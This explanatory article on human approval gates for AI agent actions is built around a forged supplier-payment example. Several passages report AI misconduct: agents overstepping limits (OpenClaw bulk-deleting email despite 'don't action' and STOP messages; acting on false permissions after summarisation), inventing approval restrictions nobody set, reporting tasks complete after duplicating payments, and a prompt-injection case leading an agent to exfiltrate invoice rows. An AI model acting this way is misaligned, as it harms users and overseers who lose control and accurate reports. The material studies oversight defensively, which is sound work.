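# Human approval of actions prepared by AI agents: how it works and when it becomes a formality

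## What prepare-and-approve is, and when an approval is meaningful

Prepare-and-approve is a way of dividing work between an AI system and a person. The AI system gathers information and prepares a sensitive action, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a customer. A person then reviews the action and approves, edits or refuses it. The action takes effect only after the person approves it.

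An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a mailbox or submit a bank transfer. Each tool call is one operation with its exact arguments, such as "send this file to this address". The language model inside the agent only writes the request, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The point between request and execution where the software can wait is the approval gate. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's cloud platform, describes software that records the pending call and its arguments, then pauses before the tool runs. The prepared action and whatever the software shows to justify it make up the proposal, and the person who decides on it is the reviewer.

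Approval gates are common. Wang, Li and Tian looked at 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, and found that 15 asked people to approve individual operations (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

### A supplier with a new bank account

An accounts agent, for example, might handle payments to a company's suppliers. It reads an invoice for 18,400 and a purchase order with the same supplier, goods and amount. It also reads a recent email, apparently from the supplier's finance office, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent fills in a payment to the new account. The reviewer, a finance clerk, then gets a card that reads "Pay supplier 18,400, matches purchase order" and has two buttons.

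Everything on the card is true. The amount matches the purchase order, which contains no bank details to compare. Whether the payment is safe depends entirely on the email, and the card would be the same whether the supplier had really changed banks or a criminal had written in the supplier's name. In the second case, a fraud called business email compromise, the 18,400 would never reach the supplier.

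Some approval cards are this bare. Cloudflare's sample screen for approving an expense shows an amount, a short description, the requester's name and the buttons, although the same guide advises developers to show all the arguments of an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the supplier payment. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is the source of the file's contents, as it was the source of the account number in the supplier case.

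### Watching an agent, and checking its work afterwards

The company could instead let the agent pay invoices by itself while the clerk watches a live log and can press a stop button. Or it could let the agent pay and have someone review the payments at the end of the month.

The easiest way to tell these arrangements apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. At an approval gate, no payment is made. In Cloudflare's sample code for unanswered requests, for example, a request that gets no response for seven days ends in an error. If the clerk is only watching, the payment goes through if their attention lapses for a moment. Under month-end review, the payment has been made before anyone looks, and the reviewer can only try to recover it.

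Later review may be enough for work that someone can undo, such as an edit to a draft, and it never delays the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists financial transactions and emails to third parties among the irreversible actions for which later review is not enough by itself, at least where irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One agent can have different rules for different actions, reading the mailbox freely and stopping for approval only before making a payment.

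### The two-person rule in banking

Holding a payment until another person releases it is a much older practice than AI. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, credits banks and bookkeepers with pioneering it under the name dual control. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citigroup, says the person who creates the request is usually called the "maker" and the person who approves it the "checker". Regulators require versions of dual control. Under the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework*, for example, banks must have "four-eyes" checks, which include separate duties and double signatures. Businesses can also use dual control for their own accounts. With Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control*, a firm can require a second user's approval for payments above a limit set for each user, or two or three approvals for every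 payment.

Under dual control, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past two people. It began as a defence against internal fraud, but in *A Checklist Approach to Payment Initiation*, Marsh (2023) sees renewed use for it against impostors and business email compromise. Marsh works for Nacha, the body that governs the main US network for bank-to-bank payments. In Marsh's ten-step checklist, authenticating whoever requested the payment is step one, verifying the receiver's account number is step three, and internal approval is step eight, so the checker relies on work that somebody else should already have done.

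Even when a person prepares an action, a human approver can miss a large error. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). A third employee caught it, and the bank reported no impact on itself or the customer (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

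Some of this improves when an agent takes over the maker's job. Software compares the invoice with the purchase order every time, however repetitive the work is, and a simple limit in code would have stopped an $81 trillion transfer. An agent also has no bank account of its own to divert money into.

But only one person now looks at the payment instead of two. The human maker might have remembered that this supplier never writes on Sundays, or phoned to check. The agent reads text from outsiders, which can steer it. A forged email can supply the false account number and also influence the summary the clerk is supposed to use to detect the forgery, so both checks fail for the same reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour and produce material faster than people can meaningfully review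 it. The paper also points out that an agent's overseer is often its user, who wants the task finished, a conflict that is part of the reason banks separate the two roles.

### A counterfactual test

An approval is meaningful if the reviewer would probably have refused the proposal had it been wrong, and if refusing would have stopped the action. Having an approval step and a reviewer does little to establish either condition.

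Suppose the supplier really has changed banks. The clerk glances at the card and clicks Approve, and the right company gets its money. The approval was still meaningless, because the clerk would also have approved a forgery. A good outcome is weak evidence of good review: most proposals are sound, so an approval step that catches no errors can still be followed by good outcomes for a long time.

Whether an approval is meaningful can also depend on the kind of error. The same clerk might well have stopped a payment of 184,000 to a supplier who usually bills a tenth of that, in which case the approval would be meaningful against wrong amounts even though it is useless against wrong accounts. "Probably" is needed because no reviewer catches everything, and how high the probability should be depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

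Cloudflare gives four reasons to build an approval gate: compliance, safety, quality and user confidence. A signed record can satisfy an auditor, and a button can reassure a customer, even if the reviewer would never have refused anything. But neither benefit protects the 18,400. The gate may even put it at greater risk if colleagues relax their own checks because they believe somebody has looked. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that keeps the appearance of control while the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement.

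### Four conditions

What would have to be true for the clerk to stop the forged payment? Working through the case gives four conditions. They are close to those in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who start from the aim of reducing risk and ask that the overseer have causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. (They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing; legal definitions vary.)

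The clerk needs access to evidence that would differ between a genuine request and a forged one, and the card shows none. Seeing the old account number beside the new one would help, as would seeing the email itself with its full sender address. If the criminal has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, even the original email will look right, and the clerk can get useful evidence only by calling a phone number already on file.

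A clerk needs time and attention to use the evidence provided. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI systems that build and test software, one condition for effective review is a decision window longer than a competent reviewer needs. If a clerk has to check forty changed accounts and each requires a ten-minute call to a supplier, the calls alone take more than six hours. Even a clerk with plenty of time may not be able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and they count this as a failure of the oversight itself.

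The approver also needs the competence to recognise a problem and the authority to refuse. A new employee may see the changed account number and think it routine. An experienced one may recognise the warning sign but approve anyway, because a director has promised the supplier its money by noon and the last person who held up a payment was reprimanded. The two approvals look the same from outside, but training would help only the new employee.

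Finally, the decision must affect what the agent executes. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request made after the agent has already done something irreversible as notification rather than control. A refusal also has little effect if the agent can resubmit the same payment in two halves, each below the limit that triggers a review.

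The clerk can stop a forged payment only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition holds nine times in ten when the ones before it hold, the chance of stopping a forgery is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, and about a third of forgeries get through. If any one condition never holds, the clerk stops none of them. For example, giving the clerk an extra hour per payment doesn't help against this fraud if the company still shows the clerk only the card.

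### Two rates

Nobody can rerun a morning with a forged email in place of a real one, so no single approval reveals whether it would have passed the test. A long run of proposals can, provided someone knows which ones were bad. Two measurements are needed:

- unsafe approval rate = bad proposals approved ÷ all bad proposals
- legitimate approval rate = sound proposals approved ÷ all sound proposals

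In their experiments on approval screens, Hossain and colleagues measure approval rates for both unsafe and sound proposals, because a screen can lower the unsafe approval rate just by making people reject everything. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe proposals and about 92% of sound ones.

Some invented figures show how the rates work together. Imagine 1,010 supplier payments, of which 10 are fraudulent, and four different clerks.

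| Clerk | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Frauds paid | Sound payments refused | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 5 | 500 | 50% |
| Checks changed accounts | 20% | 95% | 2 | 50 | 95% |

The unsafe approval rate is not enough to judge a clerk by, because the clerk who refuses every payment gets a perfect score even though no supplier gets paid. Overall accuracy is no better. Since fraud is rare here, the clerk who approves everything is right 99% of the time and scores higher than the clerk who checks.

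The important measure is the gap between the approval rates for genuine and forged payments. A clerk who sees only the card cannot tell the two apart and so, over time, will approve both at the same rate, however strict the clerk is. The clerk who checks has a gap of 75 points but also holds up 50 sound payments. If every payment is for 18,400, the eight frauds this clerk stops are worth 147,200. Leaving aside the clerk's wages, checking therefore saves money unless each needless refusal costs more than about 2,900. A refusal that leads to a phone call and a payment the next day costs far less than that.

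Both rates, however, measure decisions rather than outcomes. If refused payments can still go out by another route, even a reviewer with an unsafe approval rate of zero does not prevent unsafe payments. Someone has to check the software to see whether a refusal actually blocks the payment.

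## The steps from gathered context to executed action

The software around the agent determines whether a refusal blocks the payment. There are eleven steps between the first search of the mailbox and the bank's confirmation: collect the context, draft the action, specify it as an exact tool call, store the call, pause, show the proposal, record the decision, check that nothing has changed, execute the call once, read back the result, and log it. A fault in almost any of these steps can make a careful review useless.

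### From the mailbox to a stored proposal

The accounts agent collects the invoice, the purchase order and the email about the new bank account. A forgery can enter at this step, and the later steps do nothing to remove it, so software that pays exactly what the clerk approved can still pay a criminal. The context can also be incomplete, for instance if the agent never opens the supplier file that contains the old account number.

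The agent then drafts a payment. If the draft says only "pay the supplier's invoice to the new account" and the clerk approves it, the agent fills in the account number and amount afterwards. The clerk should therefore approve or reject the exact tool call, with every argument filled in.

Next, the software stores the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), which presents a design for connecting agents to business software, stores a snapshot of the tool's name, its parameters, a risk assessment and the "resolved entities", the specific records that a phrase like "the supplier" refers to. After approval, the software resumes from this snapshot. If it had the model write the call again, the second version might contain a different amount or account.

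A fuller record also has to cover what happens after the clerk decides. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, tie each approval to the current state of the task, an expiry time and a single execution. Cloudflare's sample audit table stores the decision, who made it, when and why. With those fields, and a pointer to the source evidence, the record for the supplier payment might look like this:

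| Field | Supplier payment | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal number | P-2291 | A click on Approve could release a different payment |
| Tool and arguments | Send payment: 18,400 to the account ending 7731, for invoice 4471 | The agent could fill in details after the approval |
| Resolved entities | Supplier 0417 in the company's supplier file | The name could match two suppliers |
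| Source evidence | The invoice, purchase order and email, as the agent read them | Nobody could trace the new account number to the email |
| Risk assessment | Bank account changed three days ago | The payment could look routine |
| State when drafted | Supplier active, invoice unpaid, account ending 2058 on file | The software could not tell that something had changed |
| Expiry | Friday, 17:00 | An old approval could release a payment months later |
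| Single-use key | A code that belongs to this payment only | A retry could pay twice |
| Decision | Approved, with the clerk's name, the time and a reason | Nobody could tell who had approved it |
| Result | The bank's reference, and the amount and account the bank reports | The only evidence of payment would be the agent's own report |

The record has to survive a restart, because a reviewer may take days to answer. Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months without keeping the agent running. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can work on other tasks while an action, such as a payment, awaits approval.

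### An instruction to wait is not a pause

In February 2026 Summer Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her real email. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies her as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages in bulk anyway.

Yue's own account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, explains how. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces most of a long conversation with a summary because the model can only take in so much text, and the instruction was lost. Yue sent messages from her phone that began with a question at 6:00 pm and escalated to "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the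 computer, and the deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OpenClaw then apologised and promised not to do it again, but this promise was no more binding than the original instruction because both were only text in a conversation.

One remedy is to save such instructions in a file, where compaction cannot remove them. VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, a guide to the agent's memory, attributes the incident to an instruction that existed only in the conversation. A file would have helped, but the model would still have had to read and obey it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) makes the broader point that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

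With an enforced pause, the tool does not run until separate software confirms that the call has been approved, so the pause does not depend on the model following instructions. Yan built one version, a proxy that sits between the agent and its tools. The proxy receives every call first and either forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. It also asks the user if its own classifier fails or returns a low-confidence result.

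A proxy can only hold the calls that pass through it. Yue's screenshot shows OpenClaw using terminal commands, so a gate on a dedicated "delete email" tool would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues address this by listing every route through which an agent could make a lasting change, and refusing to start unless every route is observed or blocked. For the supplier payment, the simplest precaution is to keep the bank login in the payment software, where the agent cannot read it.

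### Why approvals belong outside the agent's memory

Compaction, which lost an instruction in Yue's case, can also add permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave invented tasks, such as correcting customer records and publishing reports, to small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A separate ledger listed what the agent was allowed to do in each task. Partway through, the model wrote itself a handoff summary, the software deleted the history, and the model continued from the summary alone.

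On tasks held back for testing, two AI readers agreed that 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained a restriction with no basis in the record, such as needing approval to publish something the agent was free to publish. False permissions were less common, at 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a person approved a rename and then withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent carried out the rename in two of four runs.

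To test whether the false permissions caused unauthorised actions, Chu replaced those sentences with neutral filler and reran the tasks from the point of the summary. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents that kept their full history took none. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chu pooled the runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48. For the invented restrictions, the main test planned in advance found no significant effect. Two larger models did not act on the false permissions in their summaries, but almost all of those cases came from a single task on which the small model seldom acted either. It is still unknown how often commercial agents do this, though Chu cites an OpenAI report of an agent in training that followed restrictions its predecessor had made up.

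Part of the trouble came from a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, invented restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%. Requests for approvals that the ledger did require hardly changed.

Correcting the agent worked less well. Chu planted a false approval in some summaries and then appended the true permissions. The agents still took the forbidden action in 42 of 142 runs, compared with 53 without the correction. The software used the ledger to reject approval requests for actions not on it, but did not block forbidden actions. Checking the ledger before each action would have prevented the forbidden action in those 42 runs, whatever the summary contained.

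An accounts agent could make the same mistake by summarizing the clerk's approval of one payment of 18,400 as "clerk approved payments to the new account". Several of the false permissions Chu found likewise extended approval for deleting one record to other records. After the accounts agent's summary, payment software that relies on the agent's notes would pay the next invoice without review, while software that looks for a stored decision with that invoice's proposal number would find none and hold the payment.

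### Approve, edit or refuse

The software now shows the reviewer the proposal, and the action shown can differ from the action that runs. Platforms vary in what the reviewer can do next and in which program carries out the approved action.

Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock, has two options for human approval, which AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates with an assistant that books time off. With user confirmation, the employee sees the request and clicks Confirm or Reject, and the agent makes the API call if they confirm. With return of control, the employee gets a form with the values filled in and can change them before submitting. The company's own application then makes the call instead of the agent.

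LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives the reviewer more choices at a single pause. Its *human in the loop* describes four: approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond directly when the agent has asked a question. The software saves the agent's state while waiting for the reviewer. According to LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, an edit can change the tool as well as its arguments.

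| Feature | What the reviewer can do | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, user confirmation | Confirm or reject | The agent makes the call with the values shown |
| Bedrock, return of control | Change the values, then submit | The company's application performs the action |
| LangChain | Approve, edit, reject or respond | The agent resumes from its saved state and runs the original or edited call |
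| Cloudflare, workflow approval | Approve or reject, with a reason | The paused workflow moves to its next step |
| Cloudflare, Code Mode | Approve or reject | The agent's code runs again, with completed calls replayed from a log, and makes the approved call |

Editing is useful when a proposal is nearly right. In AWS's example, an employee notices that their leave starts on a Sunday and corrects the date. If they could only approve or reject the request, they would have to accept the wrong date or refuse and explain the problem to the agent. The clerk with the changed account could restore the old number and pay the invoice on time.

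An edit at the approval step can undo checks that the agent has already made. In an AWS example, an employee with five days of leave asks for three. The agent checks the balance, then the employee changes the three to 100 in the form. The agent does not recheck the balance, so the company's application has to catch the error. In payments, a clerk who types in a new account number becomes the maker of that payment, and nobody else checks it. A company that wants two people involved in every payment should send edited ones to a second reviewer and store both the agent's version and the clerk's.

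Several proposals may also be waiting at once. LangChain requires a separate decision for each, and in its default mode the application must return the decisions in the order the actions appeared. An application that mixed up the order could approve a payment the clerk had refused. Attaching each decision to a proposal number avoids this.

### When the facts change after approval

A clerk approves a payment on Friday afternoon, and the payment software sends it on Monday. Over the weekend, a colleague might pay the invoice by hand, or the fraud team might block the supplier. Zhang and colleagues use a similar case, in which a company approves an invoice update and then blocks the vendor. The agent's tool call is still identical to the one approved, but the approval no longer fits the situation. Their system, EffectMatch, cancels an approval if the target, the amount or the state of the task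 has changed.

An expiry time is easier to build but is a crude substitute. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines automated approvals in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. After the same delay, the verdict would have changed in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another. Software made these verdicts, so the percentages are weak evidence about approvals by finance clerks. Still, the gap suggests that an approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it still holds.

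The payment software should therefore compare the stored state with the current one just before it sends the money. If the comparison leaves out the supplier's status, the software pays the blocked supplier. If it covers the whole supplier file, a new phone number cancels the approval and the clerk has to review the same payment again. Even a well-chosen comparison covers only what the company knows, so it won't catch a forged email that nobody has noticed.

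### Paying once

Suppose the software sends the payment request and the connection times out. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid and its reply was lost. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, for a total of 36,800 instead of 18,400, and giving up could leave the supplier unpaid.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. When a service had carried out an action but its reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they looked up the result before trying again.

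Looking it up fails when the first request is still on its way. The agent checks, finds no payment and sends another, and then the first one goes through. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases. Waiting a little did not save them: all 123 agents that held off for at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. In another test the network delivered a single request twice, with no error message to alert the agent, and the duplicate rate was 74%. (Li caused these faults deliberately. In runs without a fault there were no duplicates, so the figures are not rates for ordinary payments.)

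The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the software sends with the payment. If the bank receives the same code again, it returns the original result instead of paying again. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the end.

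It is therefore safer for the payment software to choose the key and store it with the proposal. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. That works for quick retries, but a retry gets a new key if it falls into the next block or if the agent has reworded the payment reference. Two genuine payments with identical details in the same block would share a key, and the bank would make only one of them. A key tied to the proposal number avoids all three problems.

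Some services do not accept keys. For those, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* has the software retry only after checking that the action has not succeeded, and acknowledges that a small window for duplicates remains. Li's results suggest the window can be large when requests are delayed. If the service has a short, known processing time, the software can wait for that time to pass before checking. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check gave exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%.

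EffectMatch is stricter. It marks an approval as used before sending the request, so a crash cannot make the approval usable again. If a payment's outcome is unclear, someone has to find out what happened before the payment is resent. The supplier may get its money a day late, but that is usually a smaller problem than recovering a second payment.

### Reading back the result and logging it

An agent's own report is weak evidence that a payment went as planned. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The payment software should get the amount and account number from the bank and compare them with the approved call.

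It should also look for changes that nobody requested. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, marking the invoice as paid triggers a database rule that adds a notification the approval didn't cover. Someone who checks only the invoice would see a success. EffectMatch compares every change in a defined part of the system with the changes the company approved. The team tested it on twelve shopping, customer support and travel tasks, with inserted faults such as missing or altered values. It accepted all 36 clean runs and blocked all 117 wrong results, while a workflow that reacted only to error messages let all 117 through. However, the researchers chose the faults and had to specify each task's correct outcome beforehand, which is much of the work in a real company.

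EffectMatch could block those results because it inspected the changes before they became permanent. Many outside services don't allow this, and a check afterwards cannot undo a bank transfer, but it can still stop the follow-up work. EffectMatch writes each result to a journal. Later tasks, such as telling the supplier that the money is on its way, go ahead only if the journal records an exact match, and they wait if the entry is missing.

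The log is also where an investigator would start after a fraud, but it is easy to build one that doesn't help much. Cloudflare describes its sample audit table as immutable, but the sample code creates an ordinary database table and does nothing to prevent later changes. The table also has no column for the payment's arguments, so an investigator would have to find those elsewhere. The Approve button in the accompanying sample screen sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks it, so a company that combined the two samples unchanged would log every approval under that name.

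## Which actions are sent to a person

A clerk can refuse a payment only if the software holds it for review. An accounts agent may make hundreds of tool calls, mostly searches and lookups, while paying one morning's invoices, and nobody could usefully approve them all. Someone therefore has to choose in advance which calls need the clerk's approval. If a payment to a new account isn't one of them, the clerk can't stop it, however carefully they review the rest.

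### Reversibility and harm

The usual way to sort actions is by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate built on these two measures. Five of the accounts agent's possible actions might come out like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Rule |
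|---|---|---|---|
| Move a duplicate invoice to the trash | Yes, for 30 days | Small | Allow |
| Send the supplier a standard "invoice received" email | No | Small | Allow |
| Replace the account number in the supplier file | Yes, until a payment uses it | Large | Ask |
| Pay 18,400 to the new account | Seldom, once the money has moved | Large | Ask |
| Permanently delete the payment log | No | Large | Forbid |

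Nobody can unsend the email, but an unnecessary acknowledgement takes the supplier only a few seconds to read, which doesn't justify interrupting the clerk. A change to the supplier file does justify it because, although the old number is easy to restore, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until someone notices the error.

Suppose the company lets the agent edit the supplier file because edits are reversible, and also lets it pay any account on file. The agent could then pay the criminal in two permitted steps without the clerk seeing either one. Huang and Zhou also warn about actions that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. They recommend limits that apply regardless of the gate's result, such as a cap on total spending.

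The payment and the deletion of the log rate the same on both measures, but the payment gets an ask rule and the deletion a forbid rule, because the agent sometimes needs to make such a payment. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so forbidding payments to new accounts would leave some real suppliers unpaid. No accounts task requires deleting the log, so forbidding it doesn't interfere with the agent's work and removes the chance that a tired clerk approves the deletion.

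A tool's name is a poor guide to a call's risk, since "delete" could apply to the trash or to the log. The automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses finer distinctions. By default, it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it created during the session. It also blocks some forced deletions whose target is hidden behind a variable, and can allow them once the agent writes out the exact path.

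### When rules conflict

In Huang and Zhou's design, the software checks forbid rules first and allow rules second, and it sends any action that matches neither to a clerk. An action that nobody anticipated therefore goes to the clerk instead of running.

The order matters most when two rules cover the same action. If one rule allows payments under 20,000 that match a purchase order, and another sends a person any payment to an account that changed in the past month, the payment of 18,400 matches both. Yan's proxy applies the most restrictive matching rule, so the clerk sees the payment. Software that stopped at the first matching allow rule would send the money. A company using Huang and Zhou's order would have to write the exception for changed accounts into the allow rule.

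Claude Code also lets some restrictions override more permissive settings. Forbid rules apply even in the mode that skips nearly every other check. If a developer marks their tool as needing a person's answer, an allow rule doesn't remove the prompt.

### One call, a plan, a session or a standing rule

An ask rule does not specify how much each approval covers. Claude Code's users can approve individual calls or a plan that the agent writes before it edits anything. They can also switch a session to a mode with fewer prompts, or write rules that last until someone removes them.

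If forty invoices are due on a Friday, a clerk who approves each call separately makes forty decisions, each about a specific account and amount. The clerk could instead approve the plan "pay the forty invoices due today" once, but might do so before the agent has opened the email about the new bank account. Reviewing a plan gives the clerk a good chance to notice a wrong goal, such as paying an invoice that the company disputes, but it is much less useful for catching a detail that turns up later. Approving a plan can also reduce later scrutiny. For example, the first choice on Claude Code's usual plan screen is to approve the plan and continue in automatic mode, though users can choose to review each edit.

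A user who approves a whole session also approves payments that nobody has thought of yet, and the approval may last longer than the user expects. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New Cowork sessions started without the permissions given in earlier ones, but a reopened session still had its permission to read or delete files in a folder. They found no way to withdraw that permission within the app.

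A standing rule covers the most actions, so its wording matters most. The forged payment would satisfy "allow payments under 20,000 that match a purchase order" but not "allow payments to account numbers we have paid before".

Approvals that a user types in conversation are hard to fit into this scheme, because people rarely say how much they are approving. Anthropic interprets these approvals narrowly. To clear a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. The approval then covers only that one action, unless the user says it is a standing approval. For example, "You can force-push" does not permit the agent to overwrite the history of a particular branch of code.

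### Checks partway through a task

A person can also check at selected points during a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to put those points. They first watched eight people use three agents for jobs such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants typically read through the agent's history from the start to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on.

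Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total expected time. The expected time from one verified step to the end of the task, given a choice of next checkpoint, has three parts:

- the time to make the check
- the chance that every step since the last check was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step where the first error might be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task

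The program works backwards from the last step to find the best next checkpoint from each position. The chance of an error grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with checks at the model's chosen points and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks added 4.5% to the time because little work was left to save. The agent made an error in every run used for this comparison, so the saving would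 probably be smaller for a more reliable agent.

The model measures only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. If the accounts agent pays a criminal, paying the right supplier afterwards does not recover the first 18,400. A schedule built to save time could easily put the check after the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems have mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A company could set those checks first, based on whether an action can be undone and how much harm it could do, and then use a model like this one to place the others.

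### When people write their own rules

Standing rules seem to reduce interruptions and set firmer limits. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

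Yan compared three designs:

- Per-action approval: 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review: a model had allowed eight of the actions in advance, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- User-written rules: 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

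The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% under per-action approval and 54% under automated review. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let through most of the actions the user had asked for.

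Most of the rules left the decision for later, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each kind of overreach.

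| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
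| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Anyone in the rules group who had chosen "never" for spending saw no prompt about the lounge pass, so the last column may leave out the people most likely to refuse it. This makes the columns an unfair comparison of how people respond to prompts. It can't explain the 20.1-point gap, though, because that figure covers all seven actions for every participant, including those that "never" rules blocked.

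The cause of the gap is less clear. The rules group made some decisions earlier, answered fewer prompts than the per-action group and had only four broad categories to work with. The experiment compares whole designs, so it does not show that writing rules itself makes people more permissive.

People may have chosen some of the "ask" rules because the categories were broad. "Never delete anything" would have stopped the assistant from deleting a duplicate itinerary, which the user wanted it to do. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action in this experiment was overreach. Keeping the decision open was reasonable, because they did not know which actions were coming.

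The study has two further limitations. First, Yan assigned the last participants only to the rules group, to bring its size closer to the others, so assignment was not random throughout. Among the people recruited before that change, the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had written rules. Second, the day was simulated and no real money was at stake.

Approving overreach was not necessarily a mistake, either, since someone may be glad to have $12 travel insurance they never asked for. But in 56 cases, a person in the rules group had said before the task that the assistant should never take a similar action, and later got a prompt to approve one. They approved it in 24 of those cases. The data do not show whether they reconsidered when they saw the details or just agreed to what was in front of them.

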